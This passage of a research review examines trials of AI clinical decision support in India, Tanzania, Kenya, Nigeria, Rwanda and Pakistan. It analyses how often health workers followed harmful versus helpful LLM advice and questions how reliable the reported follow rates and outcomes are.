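Beynon and colleagues measured these losses in a trial with 157,677 young children at 172 facilities in India and Tanzania. They gave some facilities pulse oximeters and, in Tanzania, gave others the decision tool as well. Guidelines called for urgent referral whenever blood oxygen was below 90%. The table covers children aged 2 to 59 months with a recorded reading that low.

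| | India, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter and decision tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% | 79 | 91 | 93 |
| Worker referred the child | 14 | 16 | 46 |
| Family went to hospital | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Hospital admitted the child | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Hospital recorded giving oxygen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Workers in Tanzania referred almost three times as large a share of these children with the decision tool as with the oximeter alone. Even with the tool, half of the children went without a referral, and most families who received one did not go. More children may have missed care than these figures show, because workers recorded an oxygen reading for fewer than half of the children who should have had one. Similarly, in Rwanda, fewer than 15% of the children nurses referred were in hospital within a week.

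Families had reasons to stay at home, including cost, distance and doubts about the hospital. Beynon and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which 81% of caregivers of children with severe pneumonia declined a referral even though the project helped with logistics. In Uganda, health workers referred fewer than half of the children with low oxygen despite free transport, sometimes because they believed they could manage the child themselves.

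The trial did not find the reduction the researchers expected in deaths and late or unreferred hospital admissions. Among children aged 2 to 59 months in the oximeter-only group, these outcomes were slightly more common, at 0.3% against 0.1% with usual care. Differences in how ill the children were, or in how staff recorded referrals, might explain this. But Beynon and colleagues also suggest that better detection could do harm. A worker who recognises severe illness may give a single dose of medicine and send the child to hospital. If the family goes home instead, the child gets less treatment than if the worker had missed the danger and prescribed a full course of tablets.

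### What carries over to LLMs

The people who ran these projects saw workers ignoring good advice as the main risk. They had vetted the content, so it made sense to encourage more use and closer adherence through visits, training and comparison charts. Doing the same with an LLM would be risky. Its answers vary with the wording of the note, and sometimes between two attempts with the same note, so no panel can approve them all in advance. Some of those answers will be harmful, as they were in Nairobi, so a manager who rewarded workers for following the system would lead them to follow more of the harmful advice as well as more of the helpful advice. Nurses in Rwanda rejected a quarter of the proposed diagnoses, which looked like a problem. With an LLM, rejections like these could be a useful safeguard, provided that the nurses rejected the incorrect diagnoses.

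An error in one branch of a decision tree affects every child who reaches that branch, but experts who find it can correct it for everyone. An LLM's mistakes are more scattered, and a worker cannot memorize its rules and notice when an answer departs from them. The tree in Burkina Faso also had obvious gaps, so a worker who saw a burn knew that the tool could not help. An LLM will usually answer, which is more useful if the answer is good, but the worker no longer has a clear sign of when the tool cannot help her.

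The old software required a breathing rate, which workers sometimes invented, whereas an LLM can accept a note without one. Workers can also steer an LLM more easily towards a drug they want. Without entering anything false, they can leave out a sentence or reword the note and try again until the LLM recommends that drug.

The bias towards treatment probably carries over to LLMs as well. Nurses in Rwanda accepted nearly every antibiotic that the tool proposed, and most of the antibiotic advice they rejected was advice to withhold one. If workers treat LLMs the same way, they will be more likely to override wrong advice to withhold a drug than wrong advice to give one.

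## Did clinical officers in Kenya catch harmful AI advice?

Clinical officers at Penda Health stopped less than half of the harmful AI advice. Doctors reviewed consultations from 2024, and a different panel reviewed alerts from a trial in 2025. Both groups judged that clinicians had at least partly followed just under 60% of the harmful recommendations. In 2024, clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice much more often than helpful advice, but in the trial they followed safe alerts more often than unsafe ones. Penda had redesigned the tool in between, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as following advice.

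### Advice at the press of a button

In 2024, clinicians asked AI Consult for advice by clicking a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing a type of reply. The main options were a comprehensive consultation several paragraphs long, a one-paragraph summary and a management plan. The software sent the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the reply appeared in a text box.

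Clinicians therefore decided when they needed help. Obong'o and colleagues gathered the views of 42 Penda staff, most of them clinical officers. Six said they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made. The researchers concluded that a tool like this will not help overconfident clinicians, who do not ask for advice even when they would benefit from it. Clinicians who ask only for confirmation may not look hard at a reply that agrees with them.

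Agweyu and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 for review. Penda recruited 30 doctors registered in Kenya, who compared the clinician's first note, the AI's reply and the final note. Most records had only one reviewer.

The sample included only comprehensive consultations, which made up 15% of the requests that Obong'o and colleagues counted between February and September. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61%. One clinician said the comprehensive version was better for learning and for complex cases, so the reviewers may have seen harder cases than usual. Clinicians may also treat a long reply, which they read partly to learn, differently from a short one, which they read to decide what to do next.

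The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' first notes (37%) and found harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's replies (7.8%). Nearly half of the harmful replies recommended an unsuitable drug, and about a third left out an important possible diagnosis. The reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and not acted on it in 48.

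Agweyu and colleagues describe one case in which a clinician overrode a potentially unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In another, the clinician followed harmful advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. In a third, the AI's advice reflected the wording of its standing instructions more than the patient's needs.

### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

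Agweyu and colleagues compare the share of harmful recommendations that clinicians followed (58%) with the share of beneficial ones they followed (22%), and conclude that harmful guidance was "much more likely to be acted upon". Taken at face value, these figures give a selectivity (the beneficial follow rate minus the harmful one) of about −36 percentage points, which is worse than following advice at random.

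But the two percentages measure different things. The 58% is the share of harmful replies whose content appeared, fully or partly, in the final note (67 of 115). The 22% appears to be the share of risky first notes that clinicians made safer after reading the advice (118 of 547). For some of those 547 notes, the AI gave no useful advice about the risk. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance, so they followed helpful guidance about 25% of the time (118 of 480). Excluding the notes without useful advice therefore changes the rate only slightly.

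The definition of success matters more. Clinicians changed their notes in response to the AI in 552 visits (38%), but only 118 of these changes count towards the 22%. The rest either improved notes that the reviewers already considered safe or did not reduce the risk the reviewers had identified.

A more serious problem with the 58% is that a harmful recommendation could match the final note because the clinician had written the error before asking the AI. When the researchers audited the 37 major safety concerns, they found mostly omissions, such as endorsements of existing errors, and many judgement calls.

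Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, clicks the button and closes the AI's reply without reading it. If the advice was to keep the antibiotic, the final note would match it and the case could count as harmful advice followed. If the advice was to drop the antibiotic, the unchanged note would count as helpful advice ignored. The clinician would seem to prefer bad advice without having read the reply in either case.

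Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many of the 67 matching notes contained the error from the start. The table shows what the harmful follow rate would be for different possible numbers, counting only errors that the AI introduced.

| Matching notes that already contained the error (assumed) | Harmful recommendations remaining | Followed | Harmful follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 67 | 58% |
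| 20 | 95 | 47 | 49% |
| 40 | 75 | 27 | 36% |
| 54 | 61 | 13 | 21% |

If 54 of the 67 errors were already in the notes, the gap with the 22% for beneficial advice disappears. If the fairer comparison is with the 38% of visits in which clinicians changed anything, about 40 would be enough to close the gap. Either number is possible, because if most of the 115 harmful replies were omissions or endorsements, as most of the 37 major ones were, there would be at least 58 of them. But the audit did not cover the 78 minor concerns, and clinicians may not have left every endorsed error in place.

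The review therefore neither establishes nor rules out that clinicians amplified the AI's errors. They plausibly might have, because harmful replies often recommended a drug, which a clinician can add in seconds, while good advice may require another examination or a test. Of the notes that clinicians changed, 79% had a new treatment plan and only 18% had different tests. The reviewers' ratings are public, so other researchers could check how many of the 67 notes had changed after the advice.

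Whichever explanation is right, the clinicians were a weak safeguard. In more than half of the cases where the AI gave harmful advice, the final note contained at least part of the same error. Clinicians also seem to have rarely reported bad replies. They could rate each reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Obong’o and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the ratings were negative. That is far below the 7.8% of comprehensive replies that the reviewers considered harmful, although clinicians left ratings in only 31% of the visits where they used the tool, and those ratings covered every type of reply.

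### Automatic alerts and pressure to act on them

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician filled in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved on, the software sent the record to GPT-4o. A green tick meant the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marked a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still leave the plan unchanged.

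The timing of the check affected whether clinicians would heed it. Penda first considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The developers also had to limit the number of red alerts. Early versions flagged gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda relaxed the standard.

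*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by OpenAI and Penda staff that OpenAI funded, reports how this version performed. Penda gave the alerts to about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing its output. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the alerts rated the notes from 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits in the study. In the main study period, clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

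Showing clinicians the alerts was not enough to achieve this. During the first month, when Penda provided training but did little to promote the tool, the reductions were only 6% and 4% and could have been chance. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which they called the "left in red" rate. It started at 35–40%, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts.

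The managers then began what they called active deployment. They appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and used training sessions to discuss cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved care. They also told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the alerts also began to avoid triggering them, and the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. But towards the end of the study, the left-in-red rate rose again among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved.

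Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate puts pressure on them to comply, which is risky with an LLM. Penda's managers first checked a number of red alerts and found them to be generally of high quality, but the rate counts every unresolved alert against the clinician, including any the clinician was right to reject. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician who kept the prescription in that case would have looked worse in the rankings.

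The researchers did not match clinicians' responses to ratings of individual alerts, so it is not known how often clinicians followed harmful advice. The overall fall in errors suggests that most of the advice clinicians newly accepted was good, and the doctors who rated the notes found no type of error that was more common with the tool. But some clinicians could have accepted more bad alerts without this showing up in the averages.

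The alert colours were only a rough guide to whether the clinician had made a mistake. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final check of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. So about a third of the final red alerts came in visits where the doctors saw no significant treatment error, and about a third of the final green ticks were for treatments they considered wrong. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour.

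The overall improvement may also be smaller than it appears. Abaluck and colleagues point out that doctors who see only the notes cannot tell what the clinician missed or left out. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which might have earned better ratings even where the care was the same. Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that unusually high error rates at the start and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the results.

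Patients' own reports were inconclusive. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Patients may also be poor judges of harmful prescribing. Those given medicines that the doctors considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

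Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. In three, the tool had failed to prevent a clinician's mistake, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the most serious case involving a clinician with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. Someone has to notice a problem before it is reported, so these reports are more likely to include a dramatic failure than a needless antibiotic.

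### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested the redesigned tool in a trial at Penda between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the alerts and 51 without them, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

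Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). These raw percentages slightly favour the comparison group, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics: one treated 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another treated 90 and 585. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the AI made a difference. The plausible effect of the AI ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

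The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit and could not detect a rare harm. Deaths and hospital admissions were similar, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group, but a study of such rare events would need more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of problems such as untreated high blood pressure. The trial started in the same network as the earlier study, four days after the period that study covered, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have recently used the tool and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

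Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance was safe, that it did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. But they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that care with the AI is equally safe. That warning is easier to defend than their conclusion that the tool was safe. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, adds that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

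The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. The odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. Yet prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

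### What clinicians did with unsafe red alerts

The best evidence on filtering comes from 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed in the trial. A red alert flags something in the clinician's note as a problem, so the clinician normally has to change something to follow it. This makes the figures less vulnerable to the problem in the 2024 review, where a clinician who did nothing could appear to have followed harmful advice. The counts in the table come from Agweyu and colleagues' published flow chart.

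| Panel's rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts (60%) and 712 of the 918 safe ones (78%). This selectivity of 18 percentage points means they did some filtering. With only 42 unsafe alerts, however, the true figure could plausibly be between about 3 and 33 points, and the range would be wider if some clinicians received several of the alerts.

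Clinicians fully followed 21% of the unsafe alerts and 20% of the safe ones, so the filtering disappears if only full compliance counts. Whether they caught harmful advice therefore depends on what they did when they partly followed an alert. For example, an alert might correctly recommend a malaria test but also recommend an unsuitable drug. The table would count a clinician who ordered only the test the same way as one who prescribed only the drug, even though only the first avoided the harmful advice.

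Clinicians were more cautious about the worst advice, rejecting six of the 11 alerts that the panel considered plainly unsafe and 11 of the 31 it considered somewhat unsafe. But they also rejected about a quarter of the definitely safe alerts, and they rejected 12 safe alerts for every unsafe one.

The panel judged clinicians' responses to the alerts unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases (71.6%). Clinicians had followed the alert fully in only 15 of those cases, partly in 487, and not at all in 214. Since most of the alerts were safe, the panel was mainly criticising clinicians for doing too little of what the AI recommended, rather than for accepting bad advice. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it.

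Only about one red alert in 24 was unsafe, so clinicians had few chances to learn to recognize one. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who found the infant's heart murmur, told NPR that the tool's recommendations are helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. That matches the panel's ratings fairly well. With so few unsafe alerts, a busy clinician has little reason to expect the next one to be unsafe.

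## Do community health workers filter out unhelpful AI advice?

The community health extension workers in the Kano study did very little filtering. They followed 37% of the AI's recommendations that would bring their plan closer to that of a doctor who examined the same patient, and 34% of those that would move it further away. They showed better judgement about medicines than about tests, but the doctors who treated the patients saw almost no improvement in the workers' plans. Studies of other community workers in Lagos, rural Nigeria and Rwanda have not yet shown whether those workers catch the AI's errors.

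### Two plans for each patient

Abaluck and colleagues ran the study from January to May 2025 at two private clinics, with 21 extension workers, eight doctors and 660 patients. The worker saw the patient first and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines. No test results were back yet, so the worker could make a medicine conditional, for example a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive. Software then sent the note to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, for feedback. It saved the worker's plan from before and after the feedback.

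The patient then saw a doctor, who assessed them afresh, wrote a separate plan, ordered tests and treated them. Research staff had asked patients to tell the doctor whatever they had told the worker. After the doctor had finished, research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, so that the offer could not influence what the doctor ordered. That evening or the next day, the doctor rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order.

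Because of a software fault, doctors in the first few weeks always saw the worker's original plan first. Abaluck and colleagues discarded the doctors' ratings from that period and kept those from the 491 later visits, but they used all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on a doctor's opinion. Blinding was still imperfect after the fault was fixed. Doctors who guessed which plan was AI-assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they believed the AI had helped with it. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the results.

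### What the workers followed

After reading the feedback, workers changed the medicines in 54% of visits, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. To find out whether they had chosen well, the researchers used another LLM, GPT-5, to list every change the AI recommended and assess whether it would make the worker's plan more or less like the doctor's. They then used GPT-5 to compare the worker's plans from before and after the feedback and identify which of those changes the worker had made.

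The AI recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have moved the plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further from the doctor's. The other 12% would have done neither, for instance by replacing one drug the doctor had not prescribed with another. The table shows how many recommendations of each kind workers followed per patient, and the resulting selectivity.

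| Recommendation about | Towards the doctor's plan: followed | Away from the doctor's plan: followed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.739 of 1.980 (37%) | 0.444 of 1.324 (34%) | 4 points |
| Medicines | 0.252 of 0.488 (52%) | 0.150 of 0.429 (35%) | 17 points |
| Tests | 0.178 of 0.369 (48%) | 0.219 of 0.486 (45%) | 3 points |
| Advice to the patient | 0.122 of 0.362 (34%) | 0.018 of 0.157 (11%) | 22 points |
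| History and examination | 0.178 of 0.733 (24%) | 0.050 of 0.219 (23%) | 1 point |

An overall selectivity of 4 points is close to no filtering. If every recommendation is treated as independent, the plausible range is roughly zero to 8 points, but the real uncertainty is greater because the same 21 workers made all the decisions. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers did not screen out the AI's less useful recommendations.

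The overall figure is so low partly because workers seldom followed recommendations about the patient's history and examination, such as measuring the blood pressure again. These were the largest group, and most of them were good. Among the other recommendations, workers followed 45% of the good ones and 36% of the bad ones, a selectivity of 9 points. Workers may also have followed some history and examination recommendations without changing the note, for example if they asked a question the AI suggested and the answer was unremarkable.

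Workers did show some judgement about medicines and about advice to patients, such as how to care for themselves at home. The result for advice is based on few cases. Only about 100 such recommendations went against the doctor's plan, and workers followed about a dozen of them.

Workers did little better than chance at filtering out unhelpful advice about which tests to order, and the AI's test recommendations were wrong more often than right by the doctors' standard. As a result, the workers' test orders matched the doctors' slightly less after seeing the AI's advice than before. An extra test may look harmless to a worker who plans to treat only if the result is positive. These tests also cost little, around 50 US cents for a urine test, for example.

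The laboratory results also show both good and bad advice getting through. The study took place in the dry season, and only 15 of the 575 patients with a known malaria status had the disease, but the workers had planned to test more than half of the 575. After the AI's feedback, they ordered 30 fewer malaria tests overall, which was mostly sensible. They also ordered 15 more tests for urinary infection, only one of which was positive, while their revised plans still omitted the test for 12 of the 15 women and girls whose urine results pointed to an infection. The extra anaemia tests were no better targeted than the extra urinary tests.

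One of the dropped malaria tests was for a patient who did have malaria. In this case, mentioned earlier, the worker deleted the test but kept the drug. It is hard to classify as advice either followed or ignored. The AI was right to recommend confirming malaria before treating it, and the worker changed the plan in response, but did the opposite of what the AI had recommended. If the patient had not had malaria, the worker would have planned the unnecessary treatment that the advice was meant to prevent. An intermediary can therefore add their own error while trying to use good advice.

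The workers' notes explain some, but not most, of the AI's poor recommendations. The researchers replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the doctor's, kept the worker's plan, and ran the AI again. Test recommendations that would have moved the plan closer to the doctor's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about medicines hardly changed. Even with the doctor's observations, the AI made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

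### Errors the workers did not report

After each patient, the workers answered a few yes-or-no questions about the AI's feedback, and they reported an error in 0.5% of encounters (about three of 642). But when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the feedback had contained errors. Workers had to write an explanation for any error they reported after a visit, which Abaluck and colleagues suggest may have discouraged reporting.

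Workers could also reject advice without reporting an error. They left out about two thirds of the recommendations that departed from the doctor's plan, and may have considered many of these irrelevant or impractical rather than wrong. But they left out nearly as large a share of the good recommendations, so these omissions are not evidence that they were separating good advice from bad.

The community health workers said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. At the end, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice, and 18 of 19 felt more confident in their decisions. A programme that judged the AI by these answers would conclude that it was working well and almost never wrong. The clinical officers in Nairobi also rarely gave the AI's replies a thumbs down, so a low number of complaints from health workers is weak evidence that an AI's advice is safe.

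### Why two groups of doctors disagreed

The doctors who treated the patients thought 64% of the workers' first plans were not completely appropriate, and the AI's feedback lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The feedback reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 points, from 38%, and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points, from 41%. But the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. In 51% of cases, the doctors expected the original and AI-assisted plans to cause equal harm, and in the rest they preferred the AI-assisted plan only slightly more often.

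The university doctors who read the notes for 59 of these patients saw much more improvement. They were 25 percentage points more likely to call the AI-assisted plan less harmful than to call the original less harmful. For the same patients, the treating doctors slightly favoured the original, though this difference could be due to chance. The two groups of doctors agreed on whether a plan would cause short-term harm barely more often than they would have by guessing.

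Cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to explain much of this disagreement. A plan that deals with a dangerous blood pressure reading looks clearly better to someone reading the notes than one that ignores it, but the treating doctor had met the patient, who may have come about something else.

The study cannot show which group was right. The university doctors' view is a reason not to dismiss the AI's advice as useless, especially for chronic conditions that busy clinics tend to put off. But their ratings are weaker evidence about whether workers filtered the advice well, because the university doctors saw only written records, even though they could compare the advice with the treating doctor's note.

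### How reliable are the follow rates?

The calculation treats the doctor's plan as correct. This has some support, since the university doctors reported serious errors in the treating doctors' plans for only two of the 59 patients. But advice that differs from a doctor's plan is not necessarily harmful. Two medicines may work equally well, and the treating doctors themselves did not test most cases of anaemia. The 34% is therefore the rate at which workers followed advice that one doctor judged unhelpful, not a harmful follow rate like the one for unsafe alerts in Nairobi.

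Using GPT-5 to label the recommendations adds another uncertainty. By its labels, workers made more medicine changes that moved towards the doctor's plan (0.25 per patient) than away from it (0.15). Abaluck and colleagues also counted the medicines that appeared in only one of the two plans, the worker's or the doctor's, after two researchers had grouped equivalent drugs without knowing whose plan they came from. There were about 2.7 such mismatches per patient before the feedback and very slightly more after it. The two measures may differ because GPT-5 also counted changes that only partly closed a gap, such as a corrected dose. Even so, the workers' apparent 17-point selectivity on medicines did not make their prescriptions look more like a doctor's. For tests, both measures show a small move away from the doctors' orders.

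When the researchers also asked GPT-5 to rate harm, it predicted short-term harm from 96% of the original plans, compared with 52% in the doctors' ratings. This gap is a reason to have human reviewers check GPT-5's labels for the recommendations, though it doesn't show that those labels were wrong.

The workers' situation was also artificial, because they knew nobody would carry out their plans. They had no patient asking for an antibiotic and no reason to sell one, and a careless edit would hurt nobody. They may have been less careful than usual as a result, or more careful because researchers were watching. They had also been told in training to adopt only the advice they agreed with, an instruction many health workers in an ordinary rollout may never receive.

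In a 2025 talk, Abaluck and colleagues added that the clinics' workers were better trained than the average extension worker and that the study had missed the malaria season. During that season, many more of the patients whose tests the workers dropped would have had the disease. The study also used a small model from 2024. A better model would probably leave workers with fewer bad recommendations to filter, but nothing in the Kano results suggests they would be good at spotting those that remained.

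### Workers with less support or training

Three other studies cover community workers who may have less support or training than those in Kano, but those studies were designed to answer other questions.

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared how health workers in Lagos answered women's questions with and without ChatGPT. Twelve doctors, 12 nurses and 12 extension workers each answered 15 questions about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. They answered first from their own knowledge and usual sources, then with the free version of ChatGPT available in March 2024. They had no training in using it, and most typed in the woman's question word for word.

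Four clinicians, who did not know which answers ChatGPT had helped with, rated those answers higher on every measure. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for each profession. The extension workers' median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5 for completeness, empathy and overall preference, and stayed at 4 for accuracy and safety.

The extension workers also reported the least disagreement with ChatGPT. When asked whether they had sometimes disagreed with its responses, they gave a median answer of 1 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), compared with 2.5 for the doctors and the nurses. They had also found the questions harder than the doctors and nurses did. Munnee and colleagues did not test whether the extension workers had less reason to disagree, knew too little to object or trusted the tool.

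The study did not measure whether the workers caught ChatGPT's mistakes. The panel compared the workers' unaided answers with their aided ones, but not with what ChatGPT had written. An aided answer might be good because the worker corrected ChatGPT or copied it. The participants uploaded screenshots of their ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers could still identify the errors in ChatGPT's responses and check how many appeared in the workers' final answers.

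Such a check would be worthwhile because ChatGPT also made the workers' answers more convincing. Moosa and colleagues had eight women without clinical training compare pairs of answers without knowing how the workers had produced them. The women trusted the ChatGPT-aided answer more in 60% of comparisons, and in 70% when an extension worker had written it. The aided answers were 60% longer, at about 120 words, and harder to read. If ChatGPT makes a wrong answer sound as trustworthy as a right one, a worker who passes it on unchanged could do more harm than one who answers badly without help. The study did not compare trust in right and wrong answers.

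The telephone hotline in Nigeria is closer to the conditions in which many extension workers practise. Its trial began in June 2025 in rural parts of Kano and Oyo states. PATH's protocol summary, *CHEWA* (2025), reports that extension workers in the South-South region of Nigeria had good results when they could telephone a doctor. The researchers want to know whether an AI could give similar support without a doctor on call. As of July 2026, the programme's web page, PATH's *Large language models for health equity*, listed a protocol and a press release for the trial but no results.

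The hotline trial could show whether workers catch errors, but PATH's planned safety checks make this harder to measure because medical experts telephone the worker about any unsafe advice. If the patient then receives the right treatment, the worker may have spotted the error alone or learned of it from the expert. To tell which happened, the expert would have to ask what the worker had already done or planned to do, and only then explain what was wrong with the advice.

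The third study concerns Rwanda's community health workers, who have much less formal training than Nigeria's extension workers. The study cannot test whether the Rwandan workers catch errors, because they never see the AI's output. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) calls it a "silent" trial. Menon and colleagues planned for 100 workers in two districts to record 800 consultations on their phones. Software transcribes the recordings and translates them from Kinyarwanda into English. The researchers remove the worker's decision from the transcript and ask an LLM whether to refer the patient, what the illness might be and how to manage it. Panels of three general practitioners then judge the worker's and the LLM's referral decisions.

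PATH expected results in September 2025, and the published protocol scheduled them for no later than December 2025, but the programme's page still listed none in July 2026. A separate Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, compared LLMs' and local clinicians' answers to questions that community health workers had submitted, so it does not show how a worker responds to wrong advice.

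The recorded consultations could still show how much protection these workers might offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the LLM makes the wrong referral decision for 80 of the 800 patients and that the workers, deciding alone, were right about 50 of those 80. If workers always kept to their own decision when it was right, they would stop the LLM's error in those 50 cases. In the other 30, the worker and the LLM would have made the same mistake, so seeing the LLM's recommendation would only have confirmed the worker's wrong decision.

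## Why do people accept wrong AI advice, and do training or warnings help?

Doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its answers critically, still reasoned worse when its advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 such doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They were free to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

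Three other doctors, who did not know the participants' groups, scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with the planted errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

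The average understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the second group were sound. If the sound ones helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, on which the second group scored about 28 points lower. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the suggestions.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and had no group without AI. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of a planted error, while others may have missed a diagnosis that good advice would have given them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a similar trial in Pakistan, suggests that many doctors could be in the second group. Among the 58 trained doctors who completed it, those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional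 resources scored 42.6%. The two trials' scores are not directly comparable, because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but with a gap that wide, missing good advice could account for much of the 14 points.

The trial with planted errors also leaves open how much the training helped, if at all. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that every participant had received it, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

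Training cannot explain all of the difference between the results in Pakistan and those of an earlier trial that did not include such training. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from an LLM after adjustment. In the earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 doctors access to GPT-4, and it barely changed their scores (a median of 76% with the model and 74% without). But those doctors had less to gain because they already scored 74% without help.

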